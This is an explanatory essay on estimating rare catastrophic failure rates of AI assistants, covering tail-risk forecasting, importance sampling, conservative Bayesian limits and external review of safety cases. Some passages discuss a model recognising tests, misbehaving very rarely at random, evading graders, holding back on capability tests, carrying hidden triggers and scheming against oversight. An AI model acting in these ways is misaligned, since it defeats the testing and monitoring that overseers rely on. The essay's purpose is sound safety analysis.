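Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that passes a test once may fail on another attempt. A test that records only a pass or a failure discards this information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

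Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to forecast failures that a small test would miss. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour, and use these probabilities to calculate three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk, which the assistant's operator wants to limit, is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each of n queries is answered once.

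All three depend heavily on the few riskiest queries, and a small test set may not include any as risky as those that will arrive after release. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and pair each with the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
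4. They fit a straight line to the ten points.
5. They extend the line to a share of 1 in n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family to apply partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they don't claim to have proved that it must.

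The forecast can be illustrated with a simplified version that uses two points. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest has 10⁻⁶. None of the 1,000 would have produced a visible failure. Going from 1 query in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the points continue along a straight line, each further factor of ten reduces the exponent by a quarter of its current value. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 3 in 100,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 4 in 10,000. The riskiest of the billion queries that the assistant answers in a day would have a probability of about 9%.

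To check the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries about each. They measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with a fixed sentence that revealed a piece of information about the substance. They calculated this directly from the model's word probabilities, without sampling thousands of answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of 1 in this table means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

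| Measure | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

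The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the Gumbel method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel method's average error by about 0.7 but hardly changed the baseline's.

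A fixed sentence poorly represents all the ways a model could give dangerous help. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

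These forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They also extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but a year of the assistant's traffic is more than eight orders of magnitude larger than a test set of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the line would continue, since billions of queries lie only slightly further along a logarithmic scale. But small errors grow as the forecast extends further. If the riskiest query in the simplified example had an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for a day's traffic would fall from 9% to 0.07%.

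### Estimating without a failing input

Some dangerous behaviour may be so rare that no test query has a measurable chance of triggering it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such behaviour from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes it.

Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal signals are all unusually strong. If each signal is that strong one time in 100, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are this strong at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling would be likely to find such an event, but an analyst who understood the signals could still estimate its probability.

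One simple version of the idea tracks a distribution of inputs through the network. The analyst approximates the numbers in each layer by a multidimensional bell curve, works out the closest bell curve for the next layer, and continues to the detector at the end. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when layers share information. Suppose a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, calculates it again in the next, and checks whether the two agree. They always agree, but an analyst who treats the layers separately models the answers as two unrelated coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

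The Center stated that its experiments "have not surpassed baselines based on importance sampling". Importance sampling is a way to study rare events by making them common and then correcting for the change. A tester can alter the distribution of inputs or of answers. Suppose an altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely as in the original. The tester counts each one as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate of the original is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

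Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on small language models. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token on random inputs. For importance sampling, they searched for inputs that led to that token. For the alternative, they split the network's internal numbers into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 real inputs produced a million artificial combinations. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

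That ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same benchmark, which used 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and estimated zero. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method never estimated zero, but it tended to overestimate.

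Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, sets a series of levels between ordinary behaviour and the rare event, estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiplies the results. Nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of 10⁻⁹, and each step is common enough to observe by sampling. The method was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because it erred towards overestimates, so an operator who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

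The Alignment Research Center has since made progress on simpler networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton sets out the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* supports this for networks with random, untrained connections. Its best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computing, and their advantage was greater for rare events. However, training creates structure that is much harder to analyse. The Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers each. The Center says that matching random sampling on most of the larger ones would be "a major research breakthrough".

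### Sampling from a model made worse

The best results for trained language models in 2026 come from methods that sample dangerous answers more often. Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more likely by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of internal activity, to the model. They then apply the importance sampling correction to each answer. They could estimate harmful-answer probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, a tenth to a twentieth of what plain sampling would need.

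Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate much lower probabilities by retraining a copy of the model. The training rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for moving too far from the original. The penalty is essential because without it the copy might learn only one of two equally likely ways the original could fail. The copy would then fail often, but nearly every estimate would be half the true probability. Very occasionally the copy would fail in the other way, and the correction would then produce an enormous overestimate.

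An estimate of one in a billion is hard to check, because plain sampling would take about 10¹¹ runs to measure such a probability to within 10%. Yang and colleagues therefore mostly chose events whose probability they could calculate another way, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. They tested events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. To get estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, they needed about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Even counting the computing used for training, their method reduced the total computing more than 800-fold.

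More complicated events were harder to estimate. The saving in computing was at most 35-fold for three words in a fixed order and at most 11-fold for three words in any order. For the most common of these combinations, retraining used more computing than it saved. Real failures are more like the complicated events, since a harmful answer can take many forms.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once from an unchanged model and pause at intervals to compare them. Their method copies partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the harmless ones, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling. The average of 40 estimates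 was within a few percent of the true value, though single estimates varied widely.

Liu and colleagues' method has another advantage when testers change their definition of harm. They generated stories using one definition of toxicity, then reused them with a broader one that made toxic stories more than six times as common. Their estimates mostly stayed within a few percent of the true value, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low because the altered model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

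Yang and colleagues' lowest probabilities, around 10⁻⁹, are still 36,000 times higher than the assistant's limit. But they estimate the risk of a single prompt, while the limit is an average over all queries. If one query in 10,000 concerns dangerous biology and the rest are harmless, the biology queries can have an average elicitation probability of up to 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ and stay within the limit. That is close to what the method can already measure for single words.

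But a few risky queries can dominate that average. If one biology query in a million had an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, those queries alone would raise the average to 10⁻⁹, nearly four times the limit. Angell and colleagues found differences this large between versions of the same question. They had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. An operator therefore has to estimate the risk of many queries and extrapolate to the rest. Angell and colleagues did this with 30% of their reworded questions and reliably predicted the risk of the worst query among the other 70%.

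### How the estimates fail

A failure rate depends on both the assistant and its traffic, so it changes when the traffic does. Suppose that after release, one query in a billion uses a new trick that succeeds half the time. The failure rate rises to at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 18,000 times the limit, and 300 years of tests without a failure on the old traffic would have given no warning. The Alignment Research Center suggests estimating the risk over a broader range of inputs, including everything a team of simulated attackers might produce. But it concedes that a hostile AI system could wait for an input the testers can't create, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

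Nobody can read 10¹⁴ answers, so testers have to rely on software to grade them. If the grader misses a random tenth of failures, the limit only rises from 3/n to 3.3/n. But if it never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests provide no evidence about that kind. False alarms are also a problem, since a grader that wrongly flags one answer in a million would flag 110 million of the assistant's clean tests. Importance sampling can make this worse, because it searches for answers the grader flags and may mostly find the grader's mistakes. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that evades the grader.

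A model that can recognise tests could pass them all and still be dangerous. The Center hopes that such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. If it did so once in a billion tests and then misbehaved, a billion tests would have a 63% chance of exposing it, and a good estimator might detect the danger with far fewer. A hostile model could also misbehave at random, very rarely, without needing to recognise tests. If it misbehaved on one query in a trillion, it would have a 99.9% chance of passing a billion tests and a 31% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

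Extrapolation fails when the riskiest queries differ in kind from those in the test set. If one query in ten million contains a trick that nearly always works, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. The forecast will then be far too low, even if the ten highest scores form a perfect line. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and some of their plots were not straight.

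Importance sampling has the same weakness when the altered model never fails in some of the ways that the original can. Yang and colleagues monitor how evenly their corrections are spread, but warn that this can't reveal a path to failure that no sample has taken. For one event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet this event showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling in mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy. An underestimate can be wrong by at most 100% of the true value, so missing most of the risk adds little to the mean squared error.

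## Counting the doubt that remains in the argument

However the operator estimates the assistant's failure rate, the true rate may still be higher than the claimed limit. This doubt is part of the risk, and how much it adds depends on how high the rate could be if the claim is wrong.

### Adding the doubt to the limit

Suppose an analyst can say only that p is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how likely a failure could then be on one randomly chosen use of the system. They looked for the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the analyst's statement. If the claim is true, the failure rate can be as high as ε. If the claim is false, the analyst has said nothing about how much higher the rate is, so at worst the system always fails. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

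(1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 = ε + δ − εδ

The same reasoning works for a whole year instead of one query. If the analyst is 95% confident that the assistant's annual risk is at most 1%, the chance of a catastrophe this year could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, and about five-sixths of that comes from the analyst's 5% doubt.

The formula treats ε and δ alike, so neither can be larger than the total the operator will accept. If the analyst makes a stricter claim, that the annual risk is at most 0.1%, the operator still needs 99.1% confidence in it to stay within 1% overall.

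*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British nuclear engineers met this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor. The software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A simpler hardware system provided a backup, and a review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable for the software. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 justified certainty in 1 in 1,000. According to the formula, this is valid only if confidence in the stricter figure is at least 99.91%. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 from other evidence, including the quality of the development process, and extensive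 testing later supported it.

A British study group on computers in nuclear plants later suggested adding a requirement to the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Operators would also have to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that they had reduced risk to that level. Regulators had not adopted the suggestion when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

Doubt also raises the risk under less extreme assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to judge a protection system. Three thought it very unreliable. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on no more than 1 in 100 demands, yet their average estimate of the failure rate was also about 1 in 100. The average was that high because they gave a small probability to much worse rates.

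### How much testing and prior belief can help

The worst case is implausible, because a system that failed on every use would be unlikely to reach the market. Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, so they add test results using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believes before seeing the data. For a failure rate, a complete prior gives a probability to every possible range of rates. Few experts can supply one, and an analyst who fills the gaps with a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions. These assumptions strongly affect the result when the tests contain no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 99% sure that the rate is below this figure". The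 analyst considers every prior that fits those beliefs, updates each one on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result.

In one example, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. Before any tests, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.05%. Ten tests without a failure reduce this limit to 0.085%, because a system that nearly always fails would not have passed them. After 1,000 such tests, the limit is just above 0.05%. More testing cannot lower it below 0.05%, because the expert expressed no belief about lower rates.

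The expert can get below that floor by giving some probability to the system having no faults at all. If the expert puts this at 90%, the worst case after 1,000 clean tests is 0.003%. Bishop and colleagues think engineers find such a belief easier to defend than a precise claim about a tiny failure rate. Someone might reasonably think that a simple, formally verified program is completely correct, but it is much harder to justify thinking that a complicated program's faults almost never matter.

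A strong prior belief that a system is safe can greatly reduce the testing needed, while a weak one can increase it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car whose developer wants 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The standard calculation for failure-free testing requires 275 million miles without a death. If the developer starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the developer starts out only 10% confident of that, the car needs 476 million.

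The assistant's operator wants to know about a whole year of queries, which requires a different calculation. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst-case probability that software completes a given number of future uses without failing. An analyst who considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure of 46 uses without a failure. An analyst who has only a partial version of the same beliefs and uses the conservative method needs about ten times as many.

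The next table applies their method to the assistant. In every column, the analyst starts out 95% confident that the annual risk is at most 1%. The columns differ in how much of that 95% the analyst assigns to the assistant having no catastrophic flaw.

| Clean tests | No stated chance of being flawless | 50% chance of being flawless | 90% chance of being flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
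| A day of traffic | 5.9% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| A year of traffic | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Ten years of traffic | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

A billion tests without a failure, equal to a day of traffic, hardly help. The worst case is now a flaw that would cause about six catastrophes a year. It would have a 98% chance of passing the one-day test and almost certainly cause at least one catastrophe within the year. So the objection that nobody believes the worst case is much weaker for the assistant than for a reactor's shutdown system. The 6% can be realistic even if the assistant doesn't fail every time, because if its claimed limit is wrong, one failure in 100 billion queries is enough to make a catastrophe this year almost certain.

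Even ten years' worth of clean tests is enough to meet the 1% limit only if the operator also has a strong belief that the assistant is flawless. That belief matters more as the number of future uses grows. Salako and Muhammad show that, when the number is very large, the worst-case chance of avoiding failure shrinks to the lowest probability of flawlessness that fits the evidence. All these figures also depend on the assumption that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.

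The choice of unit can cause mistakes here too. Bishop and colleagues warn against multiplying the worst case for one demand across many. With 5% doubt, the worst-case chance of failure on the assistant's next query is about 5%. If each query had an independent 5% chance of failing, a catastrophe within the year would be almost certain. But the doubt is about whether the claim is true, and that is the same for every query, so the worst case for the year is still 6%.

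An analyst can also become overconfident. The most pessimistic prior for the next query divides the probability between a failure rate of exactly ε and certain failure. If the analyst keeps that prior, a single good answer rules out certain failure and appears to prove the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior for one question on another produces this kind of unjustified optimism. The analyst has to find the worst case again for each question and each new set of results.

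Researchers continue to extend the method. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes versions that use experience from earlier systems, and others that identify when road testing cannot show the required reliability. An operator cannot use any of them to estimate how likely a large language model is to be flawless. Nobody has formally verified such a model's behaviour the way engineers verify a small program.

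### When the argument itself is wrong

A confidence figure from a statistical test covers only bad luck in the sample, not unrepresentative queries, a faulty grader or a mistake in the calculation. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they argue, the result is really the probability if their argument is sound. The full probability is:

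P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the calculated chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is about a thousand times the calculated figure, and making the calculation more precise would hardly change that total.

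Ord and his co-authors took the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their main case. Before it started, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or another object that could destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that any tiny black hole should evaporate almost at once. They added that cosmic rays have been causing collisions of at least the same energy throughout the universe for billions of years, and that dense stars have survived them. Ord and his co-authors argued that the chance of an error in a scientific argument is far larger than the tiny probabilities such arguments can produce, so nobody should take those probabilities at face value. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

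An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves out something important, or because somebody miscalculated. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in 1954, assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. But it reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. The error was in the model, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped.

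This formula is less pessimistic than the bound of Bloomfield and colleagues because it doesn't assume that a flawed argument means certain disaster, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose the assistant's safety case puts the annual risk at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the case is flawed, in which event the risk would be 20%. The total risk is about 1.1%, just over the operator's limit, compared with 5.1% under the bound. But someone has to estimate the 20%, which means judging how dangerous the assistant would seem without the safety case.

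A second argument can reduce the doubt. The evaporation of black holes and the survival of dense stars are separate reasons to think the collider is safe, so a mistake about one need not affect the other. Safety engineers call such arguments "legs". As with layers of protection, the benefit depends on the legs not sharing a weakness. An AI developer that relies on both capability tests and monitoring has two legs, but a model that can recognise when people are watching might defeat both.

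### When worse data lowers the computed risk

Operators could respond by describing their uncertainty with a probability distribution and calculating the risk from it. Satellite operators do this, but past a certain point, knowing less about where two satellites are lowers the collision risk they calculate.

Balch, Martin and Ferson explain why in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017). A conjunction is a close approach between two objects in orbit. Analysts estimate how far apart the objects will pass, describe the error in that estimate with a bell curve, and calculate how much of the curve lies within collision distance. Suppose the objects have a combined radius of 5 metres, and the best estimate is that they will pass 25 metres apart. The computed probability of collision then depends on the standard deviation of the error.

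| Uncertainty in the estimate | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 5 metres | 1 in 78,000 |
| 18 metres | 1 in 68 |
| 100 metres | 1 in 830 |
| 1 kilometre | 1 in 80,000 |

With an uncertainty of 5 metres, the probability of collision is low because the analyst has good reason to think the objects will miss. At 18 metres a collision is plausible, and the probability rises. As the uncertainty grows further, the bell curve spreads so widely that very little of it lies within the small circle where a collision would happen. At one kilometre the analyst knows almost nothing about whether the objects will collide, but gets nearly the same reassuring figure as with excellent data. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution.

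The effect would make sense if the uncertainty were in the satellites' motion. Pushing a satellite off a collision course in a random direction makes a collision less likely, and a harder push helps more, but recalculating the satellite's path with worse data doesn't move it.

A NASA group monitored any approach to its satellites with a computed collision probability above 10⁻⁷ and treated anything above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk, according to Balch and colleagues, who calculated how often two objects on a direct collision course would exceed the higher threshold. If the uncertainty in their positions is ten times their combined radius, 91% of such collisions would exceed it. At 20 times, the share falls to 65%. Above about 34 times it is zero, because no possible estimate gives a high enough probability. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that happens when the uncertainty exceeds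 about 170 metres. Uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal, and they can reach kilometres when analysts look more than a week ahead.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the right threshold depends on the quality of the data and would differ for each approach.

The same problem extends far beyond satellites, because the false confidence theorem applies to nearly all the continuous probability distributions that statisticians use to describe their inferences about an unknown quantity. For any such method, there is some false statement that it will almost always rate as almost certainly true. This is because a small enough region around the true value receives hardly any probability, so the false statement that the value lies outside that region receives nearly all of it. Balch and colleagues trace this to the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite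 must add up to one. When poor data give an analyst little reason to believe there will be a collision, the rule turns that lack of evidence into a strong belief that there won't be one.

They propose a stricter standard, under which a method may give a false statement 99% belief in no more than 1% of cases, and likewise for every other level. Confidence regions meet this standard. For example, an analyst can draw an ellipsoid around the estimated position of each satellite, large enough to contain the true position with 99.9% confidence. The operator moves a satellite if the two ellipsoids come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. If the usual assumptions about errors hold, this limits the risk of collision to 0.227%. With this method, worse data makes the ellipsoids larger and an alarm more likely. The method also produces more false alarms, although an operator with a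 few days to spare can collect better data before deciding.

A Bayesian can reply that the low probability was correct. If satellites tracked to within a kilometre could be almost anywhere in that area, only about 1 in 80,000 such approaches would end in a collision. The theorem describes what happens when a collision is coming, but the operator doesn't know whether one is and has to consider all the approaches that look like this one. In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2019) accepts part of this reply, since he thinks analysts should use genuine prior information when they have it. He is concerned about the many cases where they have none and choose a default prior. Balch and colleagues also concede that a method can have good long-run error rates and still give plainly counterintuitive results.

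Both sides can be right, because they answer different questions. The computed probability may correctly describe how often such approaches end in collision without showing how many of the real collisions an operator would catch. A threshold on that probability also creates a bad incentive, because an operator can pass it by tracking satellites less carefully.

An AI developer could pass a threshold in the same way. Suppose an analyst believes that the assistant contains one hidden trigger, and that only one of the possible triggers would be catastrophic. If the analyst has narrowed the possibilities to 50 equally likely triggers, the risk is 2%, which is over the operator's limit. An analyst who has investigated less and still has 5,000 equally likely possibilities calculates a risk of 0.02%, which is under the limit.

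### Confidence in AI safety cases

The most developed attempt to assess doubt in AI safety cases uses a method called Assurance 2.0. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say the goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They assess whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, whether the argument withstands deliberate attempts to refute it, and what risks remain. A reason to doubt part of the argument is called a defeater.

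In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depended on three others, to which they assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 43%. Without assuming independence, the doubts of 40%, 10% and 20% add up to 70%, so the chance that all three are true is only guaranteed to be at least 30%.

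They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in this small part of the argument. Because it had seven components, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each one. If the assistant's operator allowed 0.5% for doubt, as in the earlier example, each component would need about 99.93%. A complete safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues expect such figures to be very hard to reach, though they note that several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

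They also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of similar models can make the same error every time.

Some doubts cannot be estimated. The template relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test in advance for attacks that nobody has thought of. If the monitoring is in doubt, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the resulting risk, which depends on those same unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that society could withstand an attack that the developer failed to foresee.

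A full external review followed in April 2026. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. This kind of inability argument is the closest AI equivalent of a claim that software has no faults, because a model incapable of a harm has a failure rate of zero. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

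Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. The tests were narrow and overlapped with one another, and the developer had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

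A hypothetical calculation shows how weak support affects δ. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail the tests 99% of the time, but a model with it might still fail half the time, because the tasks are unrepresentative or because it is holding back. If the model fails the tests, confidence that it lacks the ability rises from 90% to about 95%. The remaining 5% doubt is five times the operator's annual limit, and repeating similar tests would add little evidence because they would all share the same weaknesses.

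The reviewers chose not to publish numbers of this kind. They considered the probabilities highly subjective, and most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. They also declined to assess confidence in the case as a whole, because too many defeaters remained unresolved. Google DeepMind had listed some of these defeaters but had not estimated the risk they posed or explained why it was acceptable.

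The reviewers also looked for disasters that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both cases weaken the assumption that ordinary oversight stops everyone except the most skilled saboteurs. But because they were accidents, they don't show that a model could cause such damage deliberately without being caught beforehand.

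The review has limits too. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter a developer's bias. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. They praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and described the gaps as typical of the field.

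A confidence figure is also of little use to an executive who doesn't understand the argument behind it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this lack of understanding is becoming more common as developers hurry and let AI write their safety documents. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but a language model can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should sign a statement of what they understand and what they don't, backed by tests of whether they can explain the argument, predict the system's behaviour and say what would change their mind. They designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

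## Finding where the tail was cut off

An operator can estimate the assistant's failure rate carefully, allow fairly for uncertainty, and still understate the risk because somebody removed the worst outcomes before the calculation. This is truncation, which treats outcomes beyond a cut-off as impossible. Reviewers usually find it in a definition, a modelling assumption or a note about excluded cases, and seldom in the results.

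### Proofs that hold inside a set

A bell curve never reaches zero, so if a spacecraft's navigation error follows one, an error of any size is possible and no controller can withstand them all. Engineers therefore choose a boundary that contains the error with high probability and prove that the craft stays safe for every error inside it. This only requires finding the worst case in a limited set, which is much easier than solving a problem about probabilities.

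Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing*, do this for a lander under lunar gravity. The lander's position and velocity are known only approximately, and its engine doesn't deliver exactly the commanded thrust. For each step of the descent, they draw an ellipsoid that contains these errors with probability p. Working backwards from the landing site, they calculate every position and velocity from which the lander can still reach it, as long as the errors stay inside the ellipsoids. If errors at different steps are independent, the errors at all N steps stay inside with probability pᴺ. They wanted a 95% chance of success over 20 steps, so they set p to the twentieth root of 0.95, about 0.9974.

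All 100 simulated landings succeeded, which the paper attributes to cautious approximations elsewhere in the method. But the simulated errors came from the same bell curves as the ellipsoids, so the simulations don't test whether real errors would follow those curves.

The proof doesn't cover errors outside the ellipsoids, which the lander might or might not survive. Kamath and colleagues account for this by calculating p from the whole descent, but engineers often use a "three-sigma" set, which extends three standard deviations from the average and contains a single bell-curve error 99.73% of the time. The chance that every error stays inside such a set is 94.7% over 20 steps, 76% over 100 steps and 7% over 1,000. If an operator proved the assistant safe on a set containing 99.73% of its traffic, the proof would leave out 2.7 million queries a day.

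The 99.73% also applies only to one quantity at a time. A three-sigma ellipsoid contains 97.1% of errors in three dimensions but only 82.6% in six, such as position and velocity together. To contain 99.73% in six dimensions, an ellipsoid has to extend to about 4.5 standard deviations.

One sign of this kind of truncation is a shift from describing likely errors to describing possible ones. In *Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Intermittent Measurements*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) design a controller for machines that steer by camera and sometimes lose sight of their target. They model the machine's drift with a bell curve, set the probability to zero beyond a fixed radius, and scale up the rest so that it sums to one. They then describe their error sets as "containing all possible realizations, rather than probabilistic confidence intervals".

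The justification for the radius is that physics limits how fast the system can change. If the radius is a real physical limit, the proof leaves out no probability, but if it is only a convenient number, the rescaling has erased the excluded probability and no later step can recover it. A reviewer should ask for the measurement or physical law behind the radius.

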